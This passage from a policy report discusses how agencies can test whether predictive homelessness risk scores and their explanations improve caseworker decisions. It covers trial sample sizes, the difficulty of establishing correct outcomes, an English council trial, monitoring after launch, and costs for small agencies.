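Here *ρ* is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how much more alike one worker's decisions are than those of different workers. With 50 cases per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The trial then needs about 4,300 reviews from 86 workers in each group, which is more workers than many agencies employ. Sanders and Vallis give estimates for planning homelessness trials in *Intra-Cluster Correlation Estimates for the Statistical Design of Trials in Household Homelessness*, but an agency would need a small pilot to estimate *ρ* for its own caseworkers.

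If every worker reviews cases in all three conditions, most of the difference between cautious and bold workers cancels out and the number falls again. But a trial with only a few workers could give a misleading average, because an explanation may help some workers and hinder others. Workers may also learn from the explanations and apply what they learned to cases without them, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

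### Which decision was correct?

The calculation requires knowing the correct decision. Later harm to a family that screeners dismissed may never be discovered, and nobody can see what would have happened to a client if the city had not housed them. California Policy Lab's *Using AI to Prevent Homelessness* (2024) makes the same point about prevention, where it is hard to know who would have become homeless without help.

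One option is to ask a panel of experienced workers, who have not seen the score, to judge each past case. The panel's mistakes would make a real improvement harder to detect. If the panel is wrong in 10 percent of cases at random, a true rise from 70 to 75 percent looks like a rise from 66 to 70, and each group needs about 2,130 reviews instead of 1,250. The panel may also share the staff's prejudices.

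The alternative is to run the trial on live cases and measure what happens to people, preferably in records that the agency doesn't control, such as hospital admissions. This avoids the panel but needs far more people when the outcome is rare. AEA RCT Registry's *A National Study of Targeted Homelessness Prevention* describes a planned American trial with at least 10,000 people in each group. It bases its calculations on an earlier study, in which 7.2 percent of people who were not offered help became homeless within a year. By the formula above, 10,000 people per group are enough to detect a fall from 7.2 to about 6.2 percent. An explanation is likely to have a smaller effect than the help itself, so a single agency is very unlikely to detect it in such outcomes.

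### A predictive tool on trial in England

The best-documented current trial in this field evaluates a model's predictions rather than explanations of them. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British research organisation, is testing a model that estimates which residents are at risk of homelessness. The Centre's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) describes the design. In Barking and Dagenham, Newham, Stockport and Test Valley, the supplier's platform lists about 500 people per council, and a separate research firm splits each list into two equal groups. Council officers contact one group to offer support. The other group is not contacted but can still use the usual services. The trial was to last three months.

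The comparison will show whether early contact helps people whom the model has flagged. The group without a call also shows how many flagged people become homeless when the council doesn't step in, and so how accurate the flags are. The design doesn't test explanations, and it can't show how many people the model misses or whether the same calls would do as much good for people whom caseworkers picked.

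With about 1,000 people in each group, the trial can find only a fairly large effect. Among high-risk people in Los Angeles, 24 percent became homeless. If the group without a call had the same rate, the trial could reliably detect a fall to about 19 percent. If that rate were lower, the proportional fall would have to be larger.

The supplier built the model without information on protected characteristics such as race. That may reassure residents, but evaluators will have to get this information elsewhere to compare errors between groups.

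The results are late. In March 2025, the Centre for Homelessness Impact expected them that autumn (*Using data to prevent homelessness*). A month later, *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?* (Arundel, 2025) gave the date as 2026. The Centre does not appear to have published any results as of October 2026.

The California Policy Lab's *HPU Early Outcomes Report* (2025) found that people who joined Los Angeles County's prevention programme during its pilot phase had better housing outcomes. The Lab warns that its methods were limited, and it expects a randomised trial to finish in 2027. Both the report and the trial evaluate the programme, so neither is likely to show whether a list of reasons helps anyone.

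### Keep checking after the launch

A test result applies only to the version of the network and the population tested. After every retraining or software update, the developer should repeat the planted-input test and the repeated runs before staff see new explanations. A program can also recalculate a few of the displayed scores each day, which might have caught the fault in Allegheny County early.

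The agency should store the score, the explanation, the decision and any reason for overruling the score. Outcomes arrive late, by six months in London's case, so in the meantime the agency has to watch for changes in the inputs, such as a sudden rise in missing birth dates. It can also hide the explanation in a random tenth of cases and keep comparing decisions made with and without it. Hiding an explanation is easier to defend than withholding help, because nobody has shown that the explanations do any good.

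A model's flags can look less accurate when the help that flagged clients receive works. Suppose that 60 of every 100 flags were correct in testing, but only 45 of the last 100 were. Chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1 percent of the time. But if flagged clients received help that prevented the predicted outcome, their flags would look wrong. Before attributing the drop to the model, the agency should check whether accuracy also fell among flagged clients who received no help.

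Before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the tool, the agency should set the conditions for withdrawing the explanation. There are no accepted thresholds, but an agency might decide to remove the explanation if the top input changes for more than a fifth of clients after retraining, if the software misses a planted input, or if staff overrule fewer wrong scores when they see the list. One named person should have the authority to switch it off. The score needs separate conditions, because it may be worth keeping when the explanation is not. If clients have already received letters with faulty reasons, the agency has to tell them and reopen the appeal period.

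### What a small agency can afford

Most of the technical tests need a developer and some computing time, but the trial is expensive. If a review takes seven and a half minutes, the middle of the range for Colorado's screening teams, 3,750 reviews take about 470 hours, or more than 23 hours for each of 20 workers. Allowing for repeated reviews by the same people or mistakes by the panel would add to this total.

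Agencies that use the same display could share a trial of it, just as the four English councils share a supplier and an evaluator. A test of the model is harder to share. The Centre for Homelessness Impact expects the signs that someone will become homeless to differ between London boroughs and rural districts, so each council has to check the model's accuracy on its own residents.

Small agencies may also have too little data. Arundel cites a Los Angeles study in which a model needed roughly 50 inputs for acceptable performance and 150 to 200 for the best performance. He suggests that councils with less data could use simple if-then rules. Such rules don't need SHAP values, so the agency can skip testing the explanation software, but it would still have to test whether the rules are accurate and lead to better decisions.

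An agency that can't afford a trial can still show staff the records and the threshold behind a score, but it should not tell staff or the people they serve that a list of attributions improves decisions.
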